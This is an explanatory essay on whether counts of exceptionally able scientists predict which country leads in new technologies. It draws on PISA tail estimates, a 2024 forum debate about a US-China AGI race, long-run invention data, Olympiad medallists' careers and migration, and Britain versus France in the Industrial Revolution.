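# Does the number of top scientists predict where frontier technologies emerge?

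## The claim that counting top scientists predicts technological leadership

Many forecasts of which country will be first to develop a new technology start by counting top scientists and engineers. The reasoning is that a government can raise money and buy equipment but cannot quickly produce more exceptionally able people, so the country that already has the most of them will get there first. "Tail talent" here means people at the far upper end of scientific or technical ability, such as the top one in 10,000. A frontier technology is one at the limit of what anyone can yet do, before it has spread. Some recent forecasts apply this reasoning to the contest between the US and China to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

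The idea dates back at least to 1911, when the psychologist William James wrote that a nation's wealth lies above all in "the number of superior men that it harbors". Zucker and Darby (2007) start from that line in *Star Scientists, Innovation and Regional and National Immigration* and test the idea statistically. They traced where 5,401 "star" scientists, the most cited people in their fields, were active between 1981 and 2004. They then tested whether places with more stars in a field also saw more firms enter that field, dating a firm's entry by its first patent application or scientific article. They ran the analysis for 179 regions of the US and, separately, for 24 other countries. They held constant the local output of patents and articles, because stars might simply mark the places where discoveries happen. In most of the six broad fields they covered, places with more stars still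 saw more firms enter.

Their explanation is that breakthrough knowledge is at first scarce and hard to write down, so a firm that wants it has to hire the discoverers or set up near their laboratories. In biotechnology, 327 scientists wrote 17.3 percent of the articles reporting genetic sequences up to 1989, though they were only 0.7 percent of the authors.

Two of Zucker and Darby's findings weaken the case for extending their biotechnology result to AI. First, they found no statistically significant effect of stars in semiconductors, in the US or elsewhere, or in computing within the US, and these are the fields closest to AI. The evidence on semiconductors is mixed, though, since Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (2002) mention a replication of the biotechnology result there. Second, Europe, together with Russia and Israel, had 32 percent of the biotechnology stars in the industry's early years,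 against 62 percent for the US and Japan combined. Zucker and Darby judge that this was enough to make Europe a major player, yet its industry stayed peripheral. Few of Europe's stars had any tie to a firm, and its share of the stars who ever worked in or with a company was 9 percent, against 90 percent for the US and Japan.

The claim has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that if two countries are otherwise similar, a new technology will more often emerge in the one with more top scientists. The strong version is that it will emerge there no matter how else the countries differ. The US and China differ in many ways, so a forecast about AGI based on talent alone depends on something close to the strong version.

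### Hsu's calculation from school test scores

In 2008, the physicist Stephen Hsu made a calculation that later appeared in arguments about AGI. He used the 2006 mathematics results from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to check whether East Asian scores cluster more tightly around their average than Western scores do. Some writers had suggested that they do, which would leave few East Asians at the extreme.

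Scores in Hong Kong, Korea and Taiwan did not bunch more tightly around their average than scores in the OECD countries. The usual measure of bunching is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average. If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the standard deviation can be calculated from the average and the share of students above any one known score. PISA's top category, Level 6, began at 669 points. In the OECD countries, the average was 500 and about 3 percent of students reached Level 6. That places 669 at 1.88 standard deviations above the average, so one standard deviation is 90 points. In Hong Kong, Korea and Taiwan, the average was 548 and about 10 percent reached Level 6, which gives a standard deviation of 95.

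Hsu then went further out. The economist Lawrence Summers had guessed that physicists at leading research universities are three and a half to four standard deviations above the average person. Hsu took four, which on the OECD scale is 500 + 4 × 90 = 860 points, and used a standard deviation of 90 for both groups:

- In the OECD countries the cutoff lies (860 − 500) / 90 = 4.0 standard deviations above the average. About 1 person in 32,000 is beyond it.
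- In Hong Kong, Korea and Taiwan it lies (860 − 548) / 90 = 3.47 standard deviations above. About 1 person in 3,800 is beyond it, which Hsu rounded to 1 in 4,000.

A gap of 48 points, about half a standard deviation, produces an eight-to-one ratio between the two rates. The first rate gives about 10,000 people in the US population, and the second gives about 300,000 in China's population of 1.3 billion.

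The steepness of the curve at that distance is what makes the result so striking, and it also makes the result fragile. Small changes in what one assumes about China move the count a long way:

| Assumed average | Assumed standard deviation | Share above 860 | People in 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 548 | 90 (Hsu's choice) | 1 in 3,800 | 340,000 |
| 548 | 95 | 1 in 2,000 | 660,000 |
| 548 | 80 | 1 in 21,000 | 63,000 |
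| 520 | 90 | 1 in 12,600 | 100,000 |
| 500 | 90 | 1 in 32,000 | 41,000 |

These assumptions are all plausible. Hsu measured a standard deviation of 95 for the three East Asian systems and 80 for Finland, whose average was also 548. The count differs by a factor of ten between those two rows. The direction of the result is much more robust than its size. Even if its average score were no better than the OECD's, China would have four times as many people above the line as the US, because it has more than four times the population. With a standard deviation of 90, the Chinese average would have to drop to about 470 for the two pools to be equal.

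Mainland China was not in the 2006 sample, so Hsu used the scores of three much smaller and richer places to estimate the Chinese average. In the discussion that followed, he said he expected the whole of China to do about as well once living standards and schooling improved, and that no more than 200 to 300 million people there lived a middle-class life at the time. At his rate, those people alone would supply between 50,000 and 80,000 of the 300,000. The 300,000 figure is better read as a guess about China's future than as a count of people alive and trained in 2008.

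More recent scores do not settle the question. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the average mathematics score in the 2025 round was 612 for the Chinese participants and 463 for the OECD countries. But the Chinese participants were Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, four prosperous coastal jurisdictions that do not represent the whole country. The 2025 scores can also be used to test the method. With Hsu's standard deviation of 90 and the same cutoff of four standard deviations above the OECD average, about 1 student in 105 in those four places would qualify, or 300 times the OECD rate. It is hard to believe that one teenager in a hundred there has the ability of a physicist at a leading university. More likely, good schooling raises the average by a lot without raising the far tail as much. The OECD equates about 20 points with a year of schooling, but it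 warns against applying that yardstick mechanically to gaps between countries.

The deeper problem is that Hsu assumes scores follow a normal curve well beyond the range of his data. His highest category began at 669 points, and his cutoff is 191 points higher, a gap of more than two standard deviations. Nobody has checked whether scores follow the curve that far out. Hsu called the extrapolation bold and not necessarily reliable, but others tend to omit this caveat when they repeat the number.

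Counting at a lower score avoids the extrapolation. Pritchett and Viarengo (2009), in *Producing superstars for the economic Mundial*, did this with the 2003 mathematics results and a cutoff of 625, which about a tenth of OECD students reach. By their lower estimates, the US produced about 240,000 such students a year and Korea 124,000. India produced roughly 100,000 despite very weak average schooling, though they extrapolated that figure from test questions given in only two states. In Korea 18.2 percent of students reached the cutoff, compared with 6.5 percent in the US, but the US had six times as many 15-year-olds.

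Applying Hsu's rates at 860 points to the same two age groups gives about 130 people a year in the US and about 185 in Korea. So the US leads Korea two to one at the lower cutoff but trails at the higher one. Which country has "more top talent" can depend on the cutoff, and no theory of innovation determines whether that should be the top tenth or the top thirty-thousandth.

PISA scores are results of school systems, families and living standards, so none of this bears on innate differences between peoples. Hsu wrote that some of the variation between countries can only come from their schools. He said the causes did not matter for his purpose, because someone who wants to know how many good engineers Taiwan will have needs to know how skill is distributed among its 15-year-olds, not why. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a mathematics score at 15 is a good predictor of who will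 later invent anything.

### From test scores to a forecast about AGI

Hsu's 2008 text doesn't mention AI. That connection came in 2024, on the internet forum LessWrong. In *China-AI forecasts*, posted there in February, Nathan Barnard (2024) argued that China was very unlikely to mount a meaningful challenge to the AI companies of the US and its allies without political reform, chiefly the rule of law. Of 53 rich countries and territories that are neither oil states nor microstates, he counted only two that are not democracies, and none without basic legal order. He reasoned that growth at the frontier depends on new firms displacing old ones, and that elites who profit from state-granted monopolies prevent this.

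A commenter replied in the thread under Barnard's post, quoting Hsu's calculation at length and adding their own forecast. If AGI was more than five to ten years away, they wrote, there was a very good chance that it would come from China, which had the engineering talent to surpass the rest of the world in basically everything, including chip factories. But the commenter personally expected AGI within a few years. This implies that a large talent pool wins slowly, while a country that already has the companies and the chips wins if the race is short.

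A reply in the same thread gave Japan as a counterexample. Japan's average IQ is at or above China's, so if the rate is 1 in 4,000, Japan should have about 30,000 people above the cutoff, three times as many as the US. Japan is also a stable democracy and richer per head than China. If technological success depended only on the number of such people, Japan should already be the centre of world technology and the likely birthplace of AGI, but it isn't. The argument works just as well with school results. *Japanese Students Earn Top Scores among OECD Countries in PISA* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that Japan came first among OECD members in all three main subjects in 2025.

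Against the bold version of the claim this is a good objection, because Japan has the people and a favourable setting besides. Someone who holds the careful version has two answers. One is that 30,000 is still only a tenth of the number supposed for China, and perhaps what matters is sheer mass. That is a weak answer, since by the same figures Japan beats the US, and the US is the country that leads. The better answer is that 10,000 is the wrong number for the US, whose laboratories are full of people who went to school somewhere else. (The objection also leans on a rather flat picture of Japan, which did lead the world in memory chips in the 1980s.)

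Barnard's institutional forecast has also run into problems. Eleven months after his post, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American systems, built by a team educated entirely in China. A 2026 commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, concludes from this that the core of the competition is the conditions that produce leading technical people, rather than chips or subsidies.

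### Whose talent counts

The same dispute also arises without any appeal to bell curves. In *The US-China Tech Wars*, Zwetsloot and Peterson (2019) report a Chinese technology executive's argument that innovation in fields such as AI depends partly on absolute numbers of scientists and engineers, and that China will soon have far more of them than the US. Degree counts support the prediction about China's numbers. Between 2000 and 2015, the number of undergraduate science and engineering degrees awarded each year rose from 360,000 to more than 1.7 million in China, and from 500,000 to 770,000 in the US. The quality was uneven. One study of the 1.34 million engineers China said it graduated in 2006 found that only about a quarter went on to jobs or programmes suitable for a qualified graduate. Zwetsloot and Peterson still accept that China will have more home-grown scientists and engineers,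 because its population is four times larger.

They reply that the US does not have to rely on its own population. They take the point from Lee Kuan Yew, the longtime leader of Singapore, who thought that China would draw mainly on its own people while the US could draw on the whole world, then about 7 billion people. They cite China's Thousand Talents programme, which recruits scientists from abroad and had brought in more than 7,600 people, fewer than 400 of whom were not Chinese citizens. In a 2012 survey by the journal *Nature*, almost 60 percent of some 2,300 scientists expected China to have the greatest impact on their field by 2020, but only 8 percent would consider moving there, compared with 56 percent for the US. People who come to the US also tend to stay. Among foreigners with American science doctorates, the stay rate (the share still in the country after a set time) was above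 70 percent in most fields, and about 85 percent for those from China.

Zwetsloot and Peterson disagree with the executive about which people to count, not about whether talent decides technological leadership. *Talent produced* is the number of top people a country educated, usually at undergraduate level. *Talent employed* is the number who work there. Hsu's number is an estimate of the pool from which talent produced is drawn. A physicist who studied in Beijing and works in California adds one to China's talent produced and one to America's talent employed, so both sides can cite the same person as evidence.

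The talent a country employs is the more plausible cause of its technology, since people invent things where they work. It is also the less stable of the two, because a change in visa policy can shift it within a few years. Denis Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026) argues that openness has been America's real advantage and that recent policies have narrowed it. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. If Simon is right, Zwetsloot and Peterson's reply to the argument from numbers is weaker now than when they made it.

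### Testing the claim against cases

Testing the claim also requires a definition of *emergence*. It can mean the place where a technology first works (invention) or the place where its leading producers first arise (industrial leadership). These places often differ, and a claim about talent might hold for only one of them, so each case needs a stated definition.

Even within pure science, which country leads depends on the measure. In *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) analysed tens of millions of articles published since 1990. They distinguished work in areas where research was already converging from work that looked surprising when published and later became routine. China has led the first kind for about a decade. Its scientists appear in nearly three times as many emerging areas as American scientists, with four times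 as many people in each. The US and Europe still lead in much of the second kind, especially in work that combines disciplines in unusual ways. A forecaster who says that China "leads" in science should therefore specify which kind of work they mean. These findings also concern only papers, which are some way from working technology.

With the terms fixed, one can put the same questions to any historical case:

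1. Which country had more tail talent before the technology emerged, both produced and employed?
2. Which country led, in invention or in industry?
3. What else differed between them? The main candidates are capital, immigration, institutions, access to computing power, and clusters, meaning places where many firms and specialists of one industry work close together.

A case is strong evidence for the claim if the country with more talent led even though its rival had the advantage in money and institutions. If talent, money and institutions all favoured the same country, the case is very weak evidence, even if people cite it often. If the country with more talent lost, the bold version of the claim is wrong for that case, and the third question becomes the interesting one.

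The first question includes the word "before" because talent moves to where the frontier already is. Zucker and Darby found that star scientists moved disproportionately from places with few colleagues in their discipline to places with many, and at the end of 2004 the US was home to 62 percent of them. A count made that year would have pointed to American leadership in industries that the US already led. Counts of talent produced are less prone to this error, but not free of it, because students also move to where a field is strong. Headcounts can also lag behind leadership. Lockhart and colleagues found that Chinese authors overtook Americans in emerging areas about five years before the number of Chinese authors approached the American number in 2016.

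The other problem is that famous cases are not a random sample. People write histories of the laboratory where a group of brilliant physicists built something, but rarely of the equally brilliant group that built nothing. We know about Europe's idle biotechnology stars only because Zucker and Darby listed all the stars first and then looked for the firms. Had they started with the successful firms, nearly every star they found would have been American or Japanese. A few well-known cases can show that the country with more talent does not always win, but estimating how often it does requires a sample that includes the failures.

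## Inventions since 1500 and the careers of Olympiad medallists

Researchers have assembled two samples that include failures as well as successes, one of countries and one of individuals. Their results seem to conflict at first. Neither a country's population nor its number of universities predicts much about where inventions come from, but teenagers' scores in a mathematics contest predict their research success decades later.

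### Half the world's inventions from one or two countries

*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) lists 54,079 inventions, from prehistoric hunting weapons to technologies from 1999. The team took every English Wikipedia article with a science or engineering tag and used a language model to remove whatever was not a technology, such as people, companies, theories, individual bridges and minor product versions. From each remaining article, the model extracted the year the technology first worked, the country where someone made the first working version, the kind of inventor and the field of use. The team then removed 1,914 entries that were duplicates or devices that never worked. The list stops at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet cover newer inventions fully. Since it records where each technology first worked, emergence here means invention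 rather than industrial leadership.

Over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time produced at least half of the world's inventions with less than a tenth of its population. Britain's share rose to about half by 1800 and fell below a tenth by 1990. The US share rose from almost nothing to about seven tenths, overtaking Britain's around 1890. If a tenth of the world's people produce half of its inventions, they produce nine times as many per person as everyone else.

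Raw population is therefore a bad predictor, but someone who believes in talent counts can answer that the leading countries had far more people with an advanced education. Hsu calculated that a modest gap in average scores could produce an eightfold difference at the top, so a ninefold difference is possible. The spread among rich countries is harder to explain this way. Australia, Canada, Belgium and Spain all reached high incomes with few inventions per head, while Switzerland had by far the most per head of any country.

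An English-language encyclopedia might favour English-speaking countries. To check, Buera and colleagues compared each country's inventions per head with its patent applications per head between 1970 and 1999. The two rankings agree well, and English-speaking countries as a group do not have more listed inventions than their patents would suggest. But for most of the period since 1960, the US had between three and seven listed inventions per thousand patent applications, while Britain, France and Germany each had about one. Buera and colleagues think such gaps reflect how often research leads to a milestone worth an article. Another possibility is that Wikipedia's editors know American inventions best. Dividing the American count by three would cut the US share of listed inventions in 1990 from about 70 percent to 44 percent, and dividing it by seven would cut it to 25 percent. The US would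 still be a leading inventor after such a correction, but it might no longer account for half of the listed inventions. There is no comparison with patents for the centuries before 1960.

### What went with invention in 17 rich countries

Buera and colleagues also asked which features of a country go with more inventions per head. Because finance data were limited, they studied only 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 1999: the US, Canada, Australia, Japan and 13 countries in western Europe. They put every variable on the same scale, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that a country one standard deviation higher on that variable had half a standard deviation more inventions per head, with the other variables held constant. The numbers in parentheses are standard errors. A coefficient less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

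| | All data together | Each country against its own past | Countries within the same year | Both adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −0.21 (0.27) | 4.09 (1.80) | −0.20 (0.26) | 4.00 (2.94) |
| Income per head | 0.50 (0.13) | 0.02 (0.37) | 1.33 (0.45) | −0.34 (0.64) |
| Universities per head | 0.34 (0.27) | 0.47 (0.46) | 0.26 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.48) |
| Bank lending relative to GDP | −0.09 (0.13) | −0.28 (0.17) | 0.07 (0.21) | −0.06 (0.14) |
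| Stock market value relative to GDP | 0.49 (0.22) | 0.38 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.33) | 0.53 (0.23) |

Richer countries invented more per head than poorer ones. But a country's inventions per head did not reliably rise as it grew richer, so income looks more like a marker of some lasting difference between countries than a cause of invention. Population matters little in comparisons between countries. It has a large coefficient when each country is compared with its own past, but population and invention both grew over the period, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero after adjusting for the year.

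The value of the stock market is the most consistent correlate. Its coefficient is between 0.38 and 0.60 in all four versions, and it clears the usual bar in three of them. Bank lending shows no clear relationship in any. Buera and colleagues suggest that invention needs investors who tolerate risk, and that shareholders do so more than banks. (Venture capital in the American semiconductor industry is a more direct example of such money.)

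These are only correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since successful inventions make companies valuable. In most of their country-level work, Buera and colleagues count a country's inventions over the preceding 50 years. If they used that count here too, many of the inventions came before the stock market value used to explain them. The regressions use about 860 observations, one for each country and year, but they compare only 17 countries.

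The number of universities is the closest thing in the table to a count of trained people. Buera and colleagues compiled lists of universities with a language model and web searches, then added up how many existed in each country in each year, so a small college counts as much as Cambridge. The coefficients are about the same size as those for the stock market in several versions, but they are much less precise. The number of universities is probably too crude a measure to show whether trained people make a difference.

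The dataset does not count top scientists or engineers, either by where they studied or by where they worked. It lists each invention under the country where the invention first worked, so an immigrant's invention in California counts as American, and the inventor's country of origin is not recorded. The 17 countries do not include the Soviet Union, China or India, which would have made the most interesting comparison because they had very large populations to draw talent from and mostly lacked large stock markets.

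Among other explanations, Buera and colleagues considered whether companies follow discoveries made by governments and universities. They compared each country's private inventions with its public ones (those from universities, governments and the military, plus basic research) over periods of 50 and 100 years. Countries with many private inventions tended to have more public inventions afterwards, and this link was closer than the link with earlier public inventions. That is evidence against the idea that public research usually comes first, although the estimates over such long periods are imprecise.

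They lean towards agglomeration, the advantage that creative people gain from working near one another. Their evidence is that mathematics and literature are also far more concentrated than population or income. Patents cannot explain the concentration in mathematics, since nobody can patent a theorem. But the same pattern would appear if a few countries had most of the exceptionally able people, because those countries would lead in mathematics, literature and invention alike.

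However, France and Germany have a larger role in mathematics than in technology, so the best mathematicians and the most inventions were not always in the same place. Mathematics was the most concentrated of the three activities through the 19th century and then spread out, while invention became more concentrated as the US took an ever larger share. If mathematical discoveries roughly indicate where the best abstract thinkers work, then those thinkers spread out during the 20th century but invention did not.

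Countries rose and fell across most fields together, which suggests that the cause was something general about the country more than luck with particular industries. Buera and colleagues fitted a model to 63 countries since 1500 that divides a country's inventions into a part due to population, a part due to the existing ideas its researchers could draw on, and a remainder called research productivity. Around 1800, when Britain was industrialising, it produced about ten times as many inventions as the average innovating country. Nearly all of that lead falls under research productivity, and only a small part is due to access to ideas. The American rise looks similar in the 19th century, but in the 20th century access to ideas grew to account for about a third of the American lead.

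This remainder would include a country's most able people, but also its capital, institutions and clusters, and the model cannot separate them. It does show that the remainder changes very slowly. The leading country changed once from 1800 to 1999, so a forecaster who always named the current leader would have been right in almost every decade. A forecast based on talent improves on that rule only if it can predict the rare change. The series cannot be used to test whether China will be the next leader, because it ends in 1999, before the surge in Chinese science that Lockhart and colleagues measured.

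### How far a teenage score predicts research

Hsu's calculation left open whether a teenager's mathematics score is a good predictor of later achievement. The best evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people whose last contest was between 1981 and 2000. They looked up each person's doctorate, if any, and their mathematics publications and citations up to 2015. Because they started from the contestants, the sample includes people who later left the subject. Only about 22 percent took a doctorate in mathematics.

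The average score was 16 and the standard deviation 11. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point went with:

- a rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of a mathematics doctorate
- 2.6 percent more publications
- 4.3 percent more citations
- a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honour in the field

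Points on the hardest problems predicted more than points on the easy ones. So differences in ability still matter even among the most able people. This is good evidence for the intuition behind counting top scientists, because it means one exceptional person is not interchangeable with several very good ones.

The contrast is greatest for the top prizes. An IMO gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. The exact ratio deserves little weight because only about nine of the contestants, or 0.2 percent, won the medal. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) reports a smaller gap across the sciences, with medallists from the international science Olympiads ten times as likely to win a major science prize as undergraduates at the world's top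 ten universities.

They also found that Olympiad medallists account for 5 percent of major science prize winners and 13 percent of those in mathematics. Olympiad scores can therefore be an excellent predictor for the people who have them but a poor way to count a country's future scientists.

Research mathematics is also about as similar to a mathematics contest as any career is, and invention is less similar. Agarwal and Gaule mention a Finnish study that found a fairly weak link between scores on an army entrance test of spatial reasoning and later inventions.

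### Equal scores, unequal careers

Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants who earned the same score in the same year but came from countries with different incomes. Among those from high-income countries, 26 percent took a mathematics doctorate. The share was 15 percentage points lower among those from low-income countries with the same score. Contestants from low-income countries also published about 29 percent less and were cited about 43 percent less. Agarwal and Gaule give these gaps as 34 and 56 percent because they treat differences in logarithms as percentages. Contestants from middle-income countries fell in between.

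In the same regressions, ability and country of origin both matter a great deal, and about equally. Coming from a low-income country is associated with the same drop in publications and citations as scoring about 12 points lower in the contest, and with the same drop in the chance of a doctorate as scoring 14 points lower. Both differences are more than a standard deviation of scores among people who were already among the best in the world.

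It is less clear why this happens. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the medallists and found no sign that those from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. According to VoxEU's *Invisible geniuses*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, these medallists were more likely to have no prominent career at all. Some of the missing mathematicians may still have done other valuable work, because an online search will miss some people without a public profile.

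Another possibility is that the scores are not comparable. If students in poorer countries train harder because a medal is their best route to a good university, the same score would indicate less ability. Training can raise scores. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule randomly assigned 620 students from 44 countries either to an online course in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics common in these contests, or to studying on their own. The course raised exam scores by 0.16 standard deviations on average. But training camps and materials are presumably better in rich countries, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Agarwal and Gaule think that weak universities and the need to earn money quickly are also likely causes, but they cannot say how much each contributes.

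They calculate that if contestants from poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have published about 10 percent more. That figure covers only people who reached the contest, and most of the loss probably happens earlier. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but sent 48 percent of the contestants and won 64 percent of the gold medals. *The Economics of Talent* (2025), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, notes that about 90 percent of young people live in developing economies, yet most Nobel laureates in science were born in the US, Europe or Japan. Counts of talent therefore partly reflect who had the chance to develop it.

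### Medallists who moved to the US

If a person's country matters so much, moving to another one should help. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) examined this with about 2,200 IMO medallists from the same 20 years. They looked up where each medallist was living in 2016 and compared those from the same country who had competed in the same year and earned the same score. Their main measure was the number of mathematics publications, weighted by citations.

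Medallists who had moved to the US had about 5.2 times the output of those who stayed home, compared with 2.8 times for those who had moved to Britain and 3.2 times for other destinations. Migrants to the US were also much more likely to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Of those who stayed home, 0.8 percent spoke there, and moving to the US was associated with an increase of 5.2 percentage points. There was no clear difference between medallists who moved to any other country and those who stayed home.

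According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, medallists who migrated to the US were up to six times as productive as those who migrated to other countries. But in the body of the paper, the sixfold gap is between migrants to the US and medallists who stayed home, and it applies only to speaking at the Congress. Migrants to the US published about 1.6 times as much as migrants to countries other than the US and Britain. Most of the gain is associated with leaving home, and a smaller part with choosing the US.

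It is unclear how much of the migrants' success was caused by the move itself. Agarwal and colleagues compare people with equal scores, which removes some of the other differences between migrants and the rest, but probably not all of them. A contest score reflects two days of work by a teenager, and universities select people for many other qualities. Someone who turns out to be a brilliant researcher at 28 is more likely to get an offer from an American university, and in that case the success precedes the move. Data on where people lived in 2016, decades after the contest, cannot show which came first.

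Missing information adds to the problem, because Agarwal and colleagues could find a current job and location for only 55 percent of the medallists and assumed that the others had stayed home. People who are hard to find online tend not to be prolific researchers, so this assumption probably lowers the average for those who stayed. In the published version of the study, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) report that most of the gap comes from differences between academics in the US and academics who stayed home, and less of it from differences in how many people became academics. Untraceable people or bankers are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gap, but American universities may still have hired the better academics.

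Better evidence on cause and effect would come from cases where chance decides who moves. Agarwal and colleagues cite one such study, by Michael Clemens, of Indian programmers who applied for American visas that the government processed partly at random. The programmers who moved earned more, which suggests that moving causes at least part of the migrants' advantage, though higher earnings don't show that they made more discoveries.

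Money also affects who can go. In a 2019 survey of 610 former contestants, 66 percent of those from developing countries said they would most have liked to study in the US, but only 25 percent had done so. More than half of them said financial aid was very or extremely important in their choice of university. Scholarships go to the applicants who impress universities most, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone attracts a quarter of the foreign contestants in the sample. Funding may therefore increase the selection problem by making migrants more able than those who stayed, a difference that would not arise if money alone decided who went.

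Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2021 that if everyone who dreamed of studying in the US could do so, the scientific output of future contestants would rise by 42 percent. They attributed migrants' whole advantage to moving. If half of it is due to selection, the same calculation gives somewhat less than 30 percent.

### Why national counts can fail even if talent matters

The results for individuals and for countries are compatible. A country's output depends on how many exceptional people work there and how much each produces. The Olympiad studies show that both vary widely, and a headcount measures only the number of people.

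Suppose one country has 4,000 exceptional scientists and another has 1,000, a plausible ratio given that China has about four times the population of the US. If each scientist in the smaller group produces 5.2 times as much, as the raw comparison of medallists suggests, the smaller group produces more in total, by 5,200 to 4,000. If half of that advantage is due to selection, each produces 3.1 times as much and the larger group leads by 4,000 to 3,100. Whether a talent count correctly predicts which country leads therefore depends on how much a good environment itself adds, which researchers have had the most trouble measuring.

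People also move, so the country that produced a scientist often isn't the one that benefits. Agarwal and colleagues found that the US was home to five times as many IMO medallists as it had produced, a far higher ratio than any other country. Migrants to the US made up 21 percent of the Nobel laureates in science between 2001 and 2019, and 33 percent of the Fields medallists between 1990 and 2018. Better schooling at home does not necessarily change this. Lee (2025) found in *From Medals to Momentum* that in countries whose IMO results had improved, later contestants were more likely to go abroad for their first degree. When a country produces more talent, some of it may therefore be employed elsewhere.

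Counting the talented people employed in a place avoids this second problem, but they gather where a field is already strong, so the count partly measures the environment. It may predict well for that reason, but a government can't use it to work out what would happen if it simply trained more people.

Place should matter less in mathematics than in most fields, because mathematics needs no factory, no large laboratory and little money, and a proof is equally valid wherever someone writes it. If medallists' careers differ this much between countries even in mathematics, the differences are probably larger in technologies that require expensive equipment and hundreds of specialists.

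## Britain and France in the Industrial Revolution

Steam power and machine-made textiles were the most important new technologies of the Industrial Revolution, which lasted from about the 1770s to the middle of the 19th century. Both first became industries in Britain. Historians usually compare Britain with France, which had scientists of about the same calibre and a much larger population. The comparison is therefore a good test of whether top scientists determine where a technology emerges. Emergence here means industrial leadership, though Britain was also producing about half of the world's inventions by 1800.

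### French science and British engines

French engineers studied mathematics in state schools, while British engineers learned their trade as apprentices. France had a civil engineering school, the École des ponts et chaussées, before the Revolution of 1789, and the revolutionaries added the École polytechnique for army officers and senior officials. Antoine Lavoisier remade chemistry, and Claude Louis Berthollet found new ways to bleach cloth with chlorine. The leading theorists of machines also lived in France, according to *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020). One of them, Gaspard Riche de Prony, published a textbook in 1790 whose chapter on steam engines was better than anything available in English.

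Counts of scientific work suggest that Britain and France were close. Ben-David writes in *The Rise and Decline of France as a Scientific Centre* that France replaced England as the centre of science in the second half of the 18th century, but only as "a slightly more successful competitor". But he also cites a tally of discoveries in heat, light, magnetism and electricity in which Britain led in seven of the eight five-year periods between 1771 and 1810. *Quantifying the scientific revolution* (de Courson, Thouzeau and Baumard, 2023) gives a broader count, covering 6,620 scientists from 1300 to 1850 and weighting them by their prominence on Wikipedia. England had the highest output per head in the 18th century, even without the English-language Wikipedia. France was relatively strongest in mathematics. France had about 22 million people in 1700, against 12.5 million in the British Isles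 and the Low Countries combined, so its total output could match Britain's at a much lower rate per head.

The two countries were less evenly matched in science after 1800. France led the physics tally between 1815 and 1830, and Ben-David considers it unmistakably supreme in science for the first three decades of the century. Yet Britain stayed ahead in machinery throughout. Manchester became the world centre of machine-tool development in the 1820s, while French manufacturers imported British machines, often illegally, and hired British workers to run them.

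Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, point to important French advances in papermaking, glass, fine ceramics and chemical processes such as bleaching, soda and dyes. If scientific talent matters, we would expect the chemical advances, because France was strong in chemistry. But steam and cotton technologies made Britain the leading industrial country.

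### Encyclopédie readers and the growth of French cities

The best evidence that an educated elite mattered to industrialisation comes from France. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) used a publisher's secret list of subscriptions to a cheap edition of the Encyclopédie, a French compendium of scientific and technical knowledge. The list contains 7,081 subscriptions from 118 French towns and cities. They matched it to 193 cities with known populations in 1750, 85 of which had subscribers, and used subscriptions per inhabitant to measure the local knowledge elite.

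This elite was much broader than the tail talent in Hsu's calculation. Among cities with any subscriptions, the rate ranged from 1 per 2,000 inhabitants in Strasbourg to 1 per 60 in Valence. The edition cost about 26 weeks of a carpenter's wages. In Besançon, where a list of names survives, half of the 137 subscribers were clergy or nobles, and 17 percent were professionals, merchants or manufacturers. Few of these subscribers would have invented a new machine, but they were likely to hear about one and perhaps invest in it.

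Between 1750 and 1850, as France industrialised, the typical city with subscribers grew by about 67 percent and the typical city without them by about 30 percent. Larger cities were more likely to have subscribers, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer also compared cities of similar size and, in some versions, similar location. Those with subscribers still grew 16 to 28 percent more. Among cities with subscribers, those with higher subscription rates also tended to grow faster. Between 1700 and 1750, before industrialisation, the link was small and could have been due to chance.

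Literacy, measured by the share of men who could sign their marriage certificate, did not predict growth, although more literate areas were already richer, judging by the height of their soldiers. Squicciarini and Voigtländer argue that literate workers get more out of the methods a place already uses, while an informed elite brings in new ones. Records of about 14,000 firms from around 1840 fit this account. Firms in innovative industries were more productive in places that had had more subscribers to the Encyclopédie, but firms in older industries were not.

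Wealth alone does not seem to explain the link between subscriptions and growth. Cities with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers, and general book sales did not predict growth. Because the edition appeared in 1777–79, when early industrial growth could already have created more readers, Squicciarini and Voigtländer repeated the analysis with scientific societies founded before 1750. Cities that had one also grew faster. They still call knowledge elites a proximate cause, because something deeper, such as local culture, may have produced both the readers and the growth.

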